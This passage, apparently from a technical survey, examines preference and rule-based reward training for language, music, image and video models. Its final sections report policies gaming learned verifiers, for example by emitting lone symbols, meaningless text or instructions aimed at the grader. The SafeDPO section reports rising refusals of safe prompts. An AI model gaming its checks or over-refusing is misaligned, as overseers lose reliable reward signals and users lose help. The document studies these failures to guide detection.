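DPO uses only the ranking of the two answers, not their total scores. Suppose a checklist has two criteria with weights of 100 and 90. One answer scores 95 and 10, and the other scores 10 and 95. Their weighted totals are 54.7 and 50.3, so the first wins narrowly. The pair passes the selection step because the answers differ by 85 points on each criterion. DPO then treats it like a pair in which one answer is excellent and the other terrible, so the policy learns to imitate an answer that fails the second criterion.

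An earlier method, ACT ("aligning to constraints"), can preserve the size of the difference between two responses' scores. In *From Instructions to Constraints*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2024) sampled several responses to each prompt, scored each by the share of constraints it satisfied, and trained the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. They also trained it directly on the best response. In one version, the gap between two responses' scores sets the margin in the ranking loss, so training pushes the two further apart when the gap is larger.

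ACT's verifiers can judge several outputs together. For example, the answers to "what happens before event A" and "what happens after event A" should not overlap. The verifier scores each combination of answers, and every answer gets the label of its combination. A correct answer can therefore be labeled as rejected because the other answer was wrong.

Wang and colleagues trained Falcon-7B-Instruct on 1,000 unlabelled examples of entity typing, a task in which the model picks categories for a name in a sentence. ACT performed almost as well as fine-tuning on the same examples with human labels. For summaries of news articles, the verifier measured how closely the summary matched the article in meaning. After a warm-up on 100 human-written summaries, ACT again came close to fine-tuning on 1,000 of them. Its summaries scored higher on the verifier than the fine-tuned model's, but their overall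 quality was not clearly better.

A yes-or-no verifier can't rank two outputs that both satisfy every rule or both break the same one. Such pairs are common on the hardest prompts. If the policy breaks a rule in 90% of its outputs to a prompt, both outputs break it in 81% of independently sampled pairs. With a margin or an added reward, these pairs would keep their human preference labels, but methods that rely on the verifier alone have no way to label them.

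### Swapping unsafe winners

SafeDPO keeps the human preferences except where they conflict with safety. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start from pairs that labellers ranked by helpfulness, with a separate label of safe or unsafe for each output. They edit the dataset before training:

- If the preferred output is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred output is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the two.
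- If both are unsafe, they discard the pair.

Let $h$ be 1 for an unsafe output and 0 for a safe one, and let a tilde mark the outputs after editing. With $\hat r_\theta$ as the implicit reward, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,\tilde y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,\tilde y_l) - \Delta\,(\tilde h_l - \tilde h_w)\big)\Big]$$

The margin is $\Delta$ when a safe output beats an unsafe one and zero when both are safe.

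The derivation gives every unsafe output a reward of minus infinity. A safe output is then certain to be preferred to an unsafe one, whatever the labeller chose, and the swap changes the preference labels to match. Kim and colleagues prove that the resulting objective has the same optimum as one that requires every output to be safe, the strict constraint that Dai and colleagues had set aside in Safe RLHF. The proof assumes that the reference model gives safe outputs at least some minimum probability on every prompt. It also assumes that the safety labels are correct, so the result does not cover unsafe outputs labelled as safe.

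They also prove that $\Delta$ does not change the optimum. Every mixed pair now favours the safe output, so the loss keeps falling as that output's lead grows, with or without the margin $\Delta$. But in a finite training run, $\Delta$ determines how long mixed pairs keep a large weight in the gradient. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 50$, a mixed pair keeps more than half its maximum weight until the log-odds of the safe output have risen by 500. This may be why helpfulness fell at $\Delta = 50$ in the experiments.

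Those experiments used a fine-tuned Alpaca-7B and about 27,000 pairs from the Safe RLHF project. The table shows results on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the answers, and partial refusals counted as refusals.

| Training | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
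|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 14.5% | 0% |
| Same, without pairs whose winner is unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 81.5% | 4% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Deleting the pairs with unsafe winners helped far less than SafeDPO's editing. The margin $\Delta$ seems to matter little. On the Safe RLHF test prompts, SafeDPO produced a high share of harmless answers even at $\Delta = 0$, and ordinary DPO with the margin but without the swap was not comparably safe.

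Five people also rated answers to 100 questions from that test set. SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, almost the same as Safe RLHF at 0.932 and 0.497. The fine-tuned model that both started from scored 0.43 for safety and 0.868 for helpfulness. The automatic judges had not rated that model the most helpful, and Kim and colleagues note that GPT-4 may implicitly favour safer answers when judging helpfulness.

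### What a swap teaches

The swap discards the labeller's reasons along with the verdict. If a labeller prefers A, the warm but judgmental refusal, to C, the curt one, the swap makes C the winner. The pair then trains the policy to avoid moralising, but also to be brief and cold. Only pairs in which both outputs comply, such as B and C, still train it to be warm.

A swapped pair trains the model to refuse if the preferred response declines to answer the user's question and the rejected response answers it. If there are many such pairs, they could account for some of SafeDPO's refusals of harmless prompts. Kim and colleagues attribute these refusals to the strict constraint, which makes the model cautious in borderline cases, and both explanations could be true.

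Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, found a similar pattern across eight model families. Models trained with DPO and SafeDPO were among the safest, but they refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers. In a run with Gemma-2, both methods also reduced the probability of the preferred answers, which the loss allows as long as the probability of the rejected ones falls further. The comparison favours Suan, the researchers' own method, because they tuned its settings but ran the others with published defaults.

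A verifier's mistakes also do more damage through a swap than through a moderate rule reward. People prefer A to the sneering D about 95% of the time, but the verifier flags only A, so the swap makes D the winner of every comparison between them. With an added reward and $\lambda = 2$, A would still lead by 2 to 1. Kim and colleagues used the safety labels that came with the dataset, so their results do not show how SafeDPO performs with an error-prone automatic verifier.

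### Is the margin a heuristic?

Nguyen and colleagues object that SafeDPO's margin is heuristic rather than derived from the objective. They derive the margin from a reward with a fixed penalty $C$ for unsafe outputs, which gives $\Delta = C$. This is the margin that Zhou and colleagues had already derived for MODPO, with safety as the rule.

However, this derivation applies to the original labels, which record how helpful people found each output. On those data, $C$ shifts the optimum by a finite amount. Once a developer swaps the unsafe winners, $C$ no longer affects the optimum, and neither does $\Delta$. Nguyen and colleagues also swap and discard pairs in practice, because a large $C$ makes training unstable. Their derivation therefore does not fully justify the margin in their own training runs either.

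Their replacement, Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO), changes how much each pair counts. Let $R = e^{m-d}$, where $d$ is the preferred output's lead in implicit reward and $m$ is the margin. In SafeDPO, a pair's gradient weight is $R/(1+R)$, which cannot exceed 1. BSO's default weight is proportional to

$$R^{1+\kappa} + R^{-\kappa}$$

which grows without limit when the lead falls far short of the margin. The setting $\kappa$ controls how fast it grows, while a pair with no lead and no margin always gets the same weight.

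BSO balanced helpfulness and safety better than SafeDPO, Safe RLHF and a two-stage variant of DPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the larger gain on the smaller model. On Qwen, the best settings were $C = 30$ and $\kappa = 0.2$, and both measures collapsed once $\kappa$ reached 0.6. Under the formula as written, these settings give a mixed pair about $2\times10^{15}$ times the weight of a pair of safe outputs at the start of training. The helpfulness pairs would then have almost no influence, so the results probably depend on something outside the formula, such as a cap on the size of each update.

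### Preferences for soft constraints, rewards for hard ones

A developer can also reserve preference pairs for constraints that are hard to score and use a verified reward for the rest. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages, using preference pairs for soft constraints, such as "in an encouraging tone", and coded checks for hard constraints, such as "output valid JSON". Its dataset has 31,088 instructions, mostly in Chinese, with an average of 7.8 constraints each.

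In the first stage, each instruction has one preferred response and three rejected ones. A language model writes the preferred response to the full instruction and the rejected ones to altered versions, in which the researchers have dropped half the soft constraints, dropped all of them, or inverted all of them. The ordering thus comes from a deliberate flaw, and the verifier only has to confirm that the preferred response is good. The loss extends DPO to several rejected outputs:

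$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y^+)}}{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y^+)} + \sum_{i=1}^{3} e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_i^-)}}\right]$$

With one rejected response, this is the ordinary DPO loss. Using several raised the first stage's IFEval score from 76.3% to 79.4% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The second stage uses GRPO, with the share of hard constraints satisfied as the reward. A language model wrote the checks, and 96.3% of them were accurate in a review of about 1,000 constraints.

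Hong and colleagues compared this division with training on all constraints together. The table gives the share of prompts on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met every constraint under strict matching.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 24.4% |
| DPO on all constraints | 79.1% | 36.9% |
| Verified rewards on all constraints | 81.6% | 41.3% |
| DPO, then verified rewards, on all constraints | 84.5% | 41.1% |
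| STAIF | 87.0% | 44.2% |

The two-stage version scored 2.5 and 3.1 points higher on the two benchmarks when it separated the constraints instead of mixing them. Each figure comes from a single run, and both benchmarks test constraints that code can check, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether soft constraints benefit. Some of the gain over the untrained model may come from imitating GPT-4.1 and Doubao 1.8, the much stronger models that wrote the preferred responses. Simple fine-tuning on the same dataset already raised IFEval to 75.8%.

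The second stage has no preference reward to keep the answers well written. Hong and colleagues checked for a drop in quality with MT-Bench, but the score rose from 7.4 to 7.5 out of 10. That test does not show whether the policy kept the encouraging tone it learned in the first stage while learning to produce valid JSON in the second.

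## Rule rewards for images, video and music

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) used an early rule reward to train a small recurrent network to write melodies. The network had first learned from 30,000 songs to predict the next note. At that stage its melodies were dull, and 63.3% of its notes were in stretches where it was stuck on one note.

The researchers turned ideas from a composition textbook into rules that a program could check. A melody should stay in key, start on the tonic (the home note of the key), follow a leap with a suitable resolution, and repeat short motifs. The rewards varied widely in size. A melody lost 100 points for each excessively repeated note but gained only 3 at the end if its highest and lowest notes each occurred only once.

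For note $a_t$ after the notes $s_t$, the total reward is

$$r_{\text{total}}(s_t,a_t) = \frac{r_{\text{rule}}(s_t,a_t)}{c} + \log p(a_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where $p$ is a frozen copy of the original network. Averaged over the policy's own notes, the last two terms are the KL divergence with a minus sign. The constant $c$ therefore plays the part of $\beta$, and the objective contains no preference reward. The learned term came from songs rather than from human comparisons, so it measures how typical a note is, not how much people like it. Human taste entered the training only when the researchers chose $c = 0.5$ by ear.

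The three learning algorithms tested all estimate how much reward will follow each possible next note. Q-learning drops the last term of the formula, so it penalises unlikely notes without rewarding variety. Ψ-learning and G-learning both use the whole formula, but G-learning multiplies the frozen network's probabilities by a learned factor instead of learning new probabilities directly. The table covers 100,000 melodies from each model.

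| Measure | Original network | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in an excessive repetition | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Leaps with a suitable resolution | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Melodies that start on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |

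The heavy penalty almost eliminated repetition, but melodies with a unique highest note became rarer. Jaques and colleagues attribute this decline to the small reward for having one. The delay before the reward probably mattered too, because training halved a reward's value for each note it lay in the future. Three points at the end of a melody were therefore worth only about 0.003 points ten notes earlier.

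Online listeners then compared pairs of melodies and gave 192 ratings. They rated melodies from all three trained versions significantly higher than those from the original network, and they preferred Q and Ψ to G. The listening study did not include a version trained on the rules alone, so it cannot show how much the KL term contributed to the higher ratings. The rules-only version did lose the style of the songs. The original network gave that version's notes an average probability of about 0.026, the same as random choice among the 38 possible actions.

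In a second experiment, on drug-like molecules written as strings of letters, the policy exploited gaps in the coded reward by repeatedly writing the one-letter molecule "N" or long chains of carbon. After Jaques and colleagues added penalties for both, the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but a standard score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42 because the policy tended to generate simple molecules.

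### How a diffusion model learns from a reward

Many image and video generators are *diffusion models*. Training adds noise to real pictures and teaches a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise gradually, often in 40 or 50 steps. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning applies to this process. Each denoising step counts as an action, and the finished picture earns the reward. PPO and GRPO then work much as they do for text, with denoising steps in place of tokens.

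DPO uses the log-ratio of a finished image or video's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Adding this up over every denoising step takes a lot of computation. *PhyGDPO* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025), a video method developed at Meta, derives an approximation that uses one randomly chosen step. It adds noise to the video and measures each model's squared error in predicting the direction back to the clean version. If $\ell_\theta$ is the policy's error and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's, the log-ratio for that step is roughly proportional to $\ell_{\text{ref}} - \ell_\theta$. DPO thus trains the policy to improve on the reference model's denoising by more for the winner than for the loser.

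### Correct objects on bare backgrounds

GenEval tests whether a picture has the composition its prompt asks for, such as a certain number of objects or an object of a certain colour. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) used GenEval as a reward for two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained with PPO, and their value model (the critic) predicts the final reward from a picture that is still noisy.

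With GenEval as the only reward, the policy often drew the right objects but simplified the scene or left the background bare. Rewards of this kind also led to repeated structures. When the researchers added HPS, a reward model trained on people's choices between images, the policy still drew the objects, and the scenes became fuller and more natural. Preference rewards cause a different problem, as pictures converge on a few favoured styles and colours.

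The numerical comparison adds a third reward, CLIP, a learned measure of how well an image matches its text. The "separate runs" rows come from training a fresh copy of the generator on each reward.

| Generator and training | GenEval | HPS | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, before training | 0.156 | 0.173 | 0.225 |
| SD 1.5, separate runs | 0.639 | 0.391 | 0.343 |
| SD 1.5, all three rewards together | 0.499 | 0.344 | 0.290 |
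| SD 3.5 Medium, before training | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.228 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, separate runs | 0.976 | 0.364 | 0.303 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, all three rewards together | 0.924 | 0.313 | 0.277 |

Combining the rewards lowered the larger generator's GenEval score by 5 points and the smaller one's by 14. Conflict between the rewards may not explain the whole loss, since only a third of the prompts in the combined runs came from GenEval's set. The starting scores are low partly because Liang and colleagues switched off classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that raises the initial reward.

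The comparison omits the HPS score of a generator trained on GenEval alone, which would quantify the problem of bare backgrounds. The evidence that HPS restores the scenery is therefore limited to sample pictures.

A KL penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but runs with and without it showed similar shortcuts once they reached similar rewards. The preference reward helped more, although it only reduced and delayed the hacking. Liang and colleagues warn that shortcuts can still take over in a long training run and recommend stopping early.

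The formula for the ideal policy predicts a clearer benefit from the KL penalty. Suppose the untrained generator leaves 10% of its backgrounds bare, and GenEval accepts 60% of the bare pictures but only 15% of the detailed ones, where objects are harder to place. With the penalty, even an infinite rule weight preserves the relative probabilities of accepted pictures, so 31% of the ideal policy's pictures have bare backgrounds. Without the penalty, that share could reach 100%. Runs with and without the penalty learned similar shortcuts, which suggests that training did not reach the ideal policy, perhaps because dropping a background is easier to learn than arranging objects in a busy scene.

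### Letting a physics score pick the winner

Generated videos often break physical laws. For example, a knife may pass through meat and leave no cut. Wang, Wang and Li (2025), in *PhysCorr*, score videos for physical plausibility and, like the developers who rank text with checklists, let the score choose the winner of each preference pair. The score is a weighted average of two parts:

- *Subject consistency* compares each frame with the next, using features from an image network, and is high when objects keep their appearance.
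- *Mechanics* depends on an easy and a harder question about the physics, which a language model writes from the prompt. A video model with 0.5 billion parameters answers them. A wrong answer to the easy question gives 0, a correct answer to that question alone gives 0.5, and two correct answers give 1.

The researchers trained this scorer on human plausibility ratings of videos for 300 prompts, with ten videos per prompt. A frozen video would do well on the consistency part of the score, because its objects stay perfectly stable. After training, VideoCrafter2, one of the two generators, was slightly less dynamic on an automated measure, which fell from 42.5 to 41.7. The other, Wan2.1, became slightly more dynamic, so exploiting this loophole was not the main effect of training.

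For the preference data, a generator made four videos for each of 108 prompts. The highest-scoring video became the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. PhysCorr then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

$$\left(\frac{b}{\hat p(s_w)\,\hat p(s_l)}\right)^{a}$$

where $\hat p(s)$ measures how common a score is among all the videos, $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the winner and the loser, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The stated purpose is to emphasise pairs with a large gap in physical quality. But the formula depends on how rare the scores are, so two videos with unusual and nearly equal scores also get a large weight.

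On VBench2, an automated benchmark that covers physics, the mechanics score rose from 65.6 to 67.1 for VideoCrafter2 and from 60.9 to 62.6 for Wan2.1. Motion rationality rose from 17.2 to 22.4 for VideoCrafter2 and from 21.4 to 24.5 for Wan2.1. General quality on the older VBench hardly changed. The average stayed at 66.0 for VideoCrafter2 and rose from 74.0 to 74.2 for Wan2.1. Some scores fell slightly, including VideoCrafter2's score for placing objects relative to each other, which dropped from 35.9 to 34.6. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the smaller differences could be noise.

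If a physics scorer chooses the winner of each comparison, it can choose the wrong video. Cai and colleagues avoid this by using real footage as the winner and generated videos as the losers. A learned model still scores the generated videos, but its scores affect only how much each comparison counts, with more weight on videos that seem physically implausible. A scoring error can then waste training effort without reversing a preference. But real and generated videos differ in much besides physics, so the policy may learn those differences as well.

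### Better physics, worse match to the prompt

A physically plausible video may not match its caption. In *When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated two videos for each of 10,000 captions with a fine-tuned version of Wan-1.3B. An automated judge picked the more physically plausible video, and another model, ViCLIP, scored how well each video matched its caption. In 51.5% of the pairs, the video the judge picked scored lower on caption match than the other. In one such pair, the picked video shows a convincing plunge and rising bubbles, but with a whole lemon instead of the slice described in the caption.

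This conflict is probably real but slight, although Meng and colleagues describe it as systematic. If physics and caption match were unrelated, the share would be 50%, and with 10,000 pairs, 51.5% is about three standard errors above that. More importantly, a preference for better physics is almost useless for predicting whether the winner follows its caption.

The judge combines measurements of motion and depth with the judgment of a language model that can process video. It automatically rejects a nearly still video when the caption implies motion, which closes the loophole in PhysCorr's consistency score. Its choices matched people's on 75.5% of 1,000 pairs, compared with 66.5% for the language model alone. When the judge rated each video separately instead of comparing two, agreement was only 18.1%. PhysCorr also rates videos separately, though its scorer was trained on human ratings.

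To protect the match with the caption, Meng and colleagues add a constraint to DPO:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad S(x,y_w)\ge S(x,y_l)\;\text{ for every pair}$$

where $S$ is the ViCLIP score. Safe RLHF's limit on average cost restricts what the policy does. This constraint restricts only the data, since each pair meets it or fails it before training begins. Enforcing it strictly would mean deleting more than half of the pairs, along with their information about physics. The method, PSDPO, instead multiplies each pair's loss by

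$$W(\Delta S) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \Delta S \ge 0\\ e^{\Delta S/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta S < 0\end{cases}\qquad \Delta S = S(x,y_w) - S(x,y_l)$$

With the chosen $\tau = 0.02$, a winner that trails by 0.01 on caption match keeps 61% of its weight, and one that trails by 0.05 keeps 8%. Because the weight is never negative, a conflicting pair still pushes the policy toward the video that matches the caption less well, just as a negative margin weakens a preference without reversing it. The full, two-stage version adds the conflicting pairs only after the first 1,000 of 3,000 training steps.

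The VBench scores in the table run to 100. The VideoPhy-2 scores are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Training | VBench, total | VBench, match to caption | VideoPhy-2, match to caption | VideoPhy-2, physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Wan-1.3B) | 83.31 | 76.65 | 3.073 | 3.675 |
| Fine-tuning on real videos | 83.10 | 77.51 | 3.063 | 3.743 |
| Same, then plain DPO | 82.79 | 77.01 | 3.073 | 3.755 |
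| Same, then PSDPO in one stage, $\tau = 0.10$ | 82.94 | 73.61 | 3.091 | 3.738 |
| Same, then PSDPO in one stage, $\tau = 0.02$ | 83.69 | 77.08 | 3.083 | 3.766 |
| Same, then PSDPO in two stages | 84.13 | 78.25 | 3.130 | 3.775 |

The two-stage version has the best score in every column, but fine-tuning alone provided about two thirds of the gain in physics. PSDPO approaches plain DPO as $\tau$ grows, so the run with $\tau = 0.10$ should fall between plain DPO and the run with $\tau = 0.02$. But its VBench score for caption match is more than 3 points below both. If runs vary that much by chance, the 1.2-point lead of the two-stage version over plain DPO could also be due to chance.

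Meng and colleagues also report up to a doubling of physical plausibility. The doubling occurred on the hard subset of VideoPhy-2, where the share of videos that scored high on both physics and caption match rose from 3.9% to 7.8%. On the whole benchmark, that share rose from 23.4% to 25.8%, slightly below the 26.5% reached by ProPhy, a competing method built on the same generator.

Reweighting cannot fix some failures. When a caption described two fluids mixing but left out the resulting colour, none of the tested models showed the colour change. A preference loss can only favour one existing video over another, so it helps little if neither shows the right physics.

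### What judged the results

The systems differ in how much rule checking they leave to trained models and in whether anyone outside the training loop assessed the outputs.

| Work | Rule verifier | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues | Coded | The same coded rules, and human listeners |
| Liang and colleagues | Mixture | The rewards used in training |
| Wang and colleagues, PhysCorr | Learned | Separate automated benchmarks |
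| Cai and colleagues | Learned, used only for weighting | Separate automated benchmarks and human raters |
| Meng and colleagues | Mixture | Separate automated benchmarks |

GenEval counts as a mixture because its requirements are fixed, but a trained model has to find the objects in an image before a program can count them. With a melody, the program can read the notes directly. Even a simple rule can therefore give the wrong result for an image or video if the model misidentifies what it shows.

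A separate benchmark can share some of those errors. VBench estimates movement with RAFT, an optical-flow network that also supplied the motion measurements for Meng and colleagues' judge. If RAFT registers flickering as movement, the error could affect both the choice of training pairs and the final score. Human raters would be a better check, and Cai and colleagues report that their raters preferred PhyGDPO's videos for physical realism. That comparison tests the whole method, including its real footage, so it does not isolate the effect of the physics scores.

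## How models exploit the errors of a learned verifier

Developers usually measure a verifier's accuracy on outputs from the untrained policy or another model. Training then shifts the mix toward both compliant outputs and ones the verifier wrongly accepts, such as the sneering refusal D.

Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 2% of an untrained policy's outputs and judges the other 98% correctly. Suppose also that training removes every output the verifier rejects and keeps the accepted outputs in their original proportions. On an easy prompt, where half of the original outputs comply with the rule, the verifier is still correct on about 96% of outputs after training. On a hard prompt, where only 1% comply, training leaves two false acceptances for every compliant output, and the verifier's accuracy falls from 98% to 33%.

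Training also samples far more outputs than a test does. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI trained a policy on 12,519 medical prompts, with 16 answers per prompt in each of five passes, or about a million answers in total. If one answer in 10,000 broke a rule in a way that the verifier always missed, a test on 1,000 answers would have a 90% chance of including none, while training would produce about 100. With a yes-or-no reward, GRPO gives the only accepted answer in a group of 16 an advantage of about 3.9, so even a rare false acceptance can have a large effect.

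### A weak and a strong verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training verifier marked as met. Two of the four main runs used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The other two used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. The settings were otherwise the same.

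A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the policy's answers at regular stages without influencing the training. The panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so its reward differs from the training reward only because of different verdicts. The panel's reward is stricter because it credits a criterion only when all three models do, so a constant gap between the two rewards is little evidence of exploitation. A growing gap suggests that the policy is exploiting the training verifier's errors.

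To quantify this, the researchers looked every 25 training steps for criteria that the training verifier had just begun to credit. For criterion $k$ of prompt $i$, let $N_{ik}$ be 1 if the training verifier credits it now but did not at the previous stage. Let $J_{ik}$ be 1 if all three panel models reject it, and let $w_{ik}$ be its weight. The *exploitation rate* is

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}\,J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}}$$

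If the verifier newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

| Training verifier | Field | Agreement with the panel's majority before training | False acceptances before training, share of all verdicts | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
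| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In the medical run with the weak verifier, the training reward rose until the end, but the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Using a larger policy did not reduce exploitation. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters received higher rewards from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

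The exploitation rate probably overstates how much the policy has learned to exploit the verifier. A policy's answers vary from one stage to the next even if it has learned nothing, and criteria that flip from rejected to credited are more likely than most to be hard for the verifier to judge. Once the policy has learned the criteria it can meet, a larger share of the remaining flips will be verifier errors. This selection effect could account for some of the initial 39% and some of the rise. The growing gap between the two rewards is stronger evidence of exploitation.

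A further check used HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by physicians, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. With the weak verifier, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper reports 25%). With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. Even with the weak verifier, the policy ended above its starting score, so exploitation erased only part of the improvement.

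Another test compared the verifiers with human experts on answers written by older GPT-4 models. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the experts. During training, however, GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B. A developer who saw only the F1 scores might reasonably choose GPT-4o-mini because it is cheaper.

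### What the verifiers missed

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each of the 53,447 false credits in the four runs, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into three types:

- **Partial compliance (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things and the answer supplies only some. An apology alone might pass "The refusal apologises and suggests a legal alternative".
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The verifier credits a claim that the answer only implies, or accepts a claim without the explanation that the criterion demands.
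- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The answer is on the right topic, or mentions a related idea, but doesn't make the specific claim.

These shares barely changed during training and were nearly the same for the weak and the strong verifier. The policy seems to have triggered the verifiers' ordinary mistakes more often, without causing new kinds of mistakes. That makes the problem hard to spot, since an answer that covers half of a criterion looks like a normal answer. Most of the partial-compliance cases involved a criterion that joined two requirements, so an easy precaution might be to split such criteria in two before training. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether this helps.

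### Knowing when to stop

Grading by three expensive models at every stage is too costly for many developers. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each prompt. They then calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives those answers with the rubric, $\ell_{\text{cond}}$, and without it, $\ell_{\text{prompt}}$:

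$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\big(\ell_{\text{prompt}} - \ell_{\text{cond}}\big)$$

The gap is normally negative. It moves toward zero as the policy learns to write the kind of answer without the rubric that it would write with it. Those answers are a good target because even the untrained policy received a reward of 0.75 from the panel on medical questions when the rubric was in its instructions, three times its reward without the rubric.

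Within each of the four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's reward was 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward peaked at or near the last step in every run, so it could not show when to stop early. However, stopping at the gap's peak had only a small practical benefit. Across the three policy sizes in the medical runs with the weak verifier, it lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward on a 100-point scale, while stopping at the training reward's peak lost 0.45 to 1.81 points.

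Because the gap takes the rubric as the target, it cannot show whether the rubric itself is poor. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel's judgements suggested that the rubrics were poor. Panel members preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for concision, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, so even correct verdicts could favour a bloated answer.

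The size of this reversal may depend partly on the instructions. The judges without rubrics were instructed to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it penalises what the rubrics encouraged. No human compared the answers. By this measure, overall quality in medicine still fell less with the strong verifier (0.95 points) than with the weak one (2.26 points).

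### Coded and learned verifiers in mathematics

A verifier for mathematics has an easier task than one that judges tone, because it only has to compare the policy's final answer with a known correct one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) found that more than 99% of the answers accepted by coded verifiers were correct. But the verifiers also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest dataset, typically because the policy had written the answer in a different form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems and give more complicated answers.

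The researchers therefore built a hybrid in which a learned verifier reviews only the answers that the code rejects. The verifier was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks after training on mathematics problems with the hybrid, compared with 55.0% after training with code alone.

Fine-tuning the learned verifier on the checking task improved it by the usual measures. It accepted 62% of the correct answers that the code had rejected, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were right, up from 68%. But after about 450 steps of training a policy with this verifier, the reward jumped, while GPT-4o, which independently graded a sample of answers, found fewer and fewer correct. The policy had learned to submit a lone symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text. Its average score peaked at 55.6%, hardly better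 than with code alone, and then collapsed. On a second dataset, the fine-tuned verifier lowered the average from 58.7% to 55.5%.

Huang and colleagues then tested many verifiers with 13 types of deceptive answer. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each verifier accepted for some of these types. The last column shows whether a policy exploited the verifier during training.

| Learned verifier | Claim of correctness before the answer | Empty symbols | Meaningless text | Instructions to the verifier | Exploited in training |
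|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reasoning model | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.8% | 5.3% | No |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 35.0% | 29.5% | 10.6% | 16.1% | Yes |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% | No |

The first two rows show that such tests don't reliably predict exploitation either. Fine-tuning halved the verifier's weakness to meaningless text, yet the policy still learned to produce meaningless text as one of its two exploits. The original verifier accepted empty symbols almost as often as the fine-tuned one, but the policy trained against it never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were not strong enough to exploit the original verifier. Chance may also have played a part, since a policy can only learn an exploit after producing it at least once.

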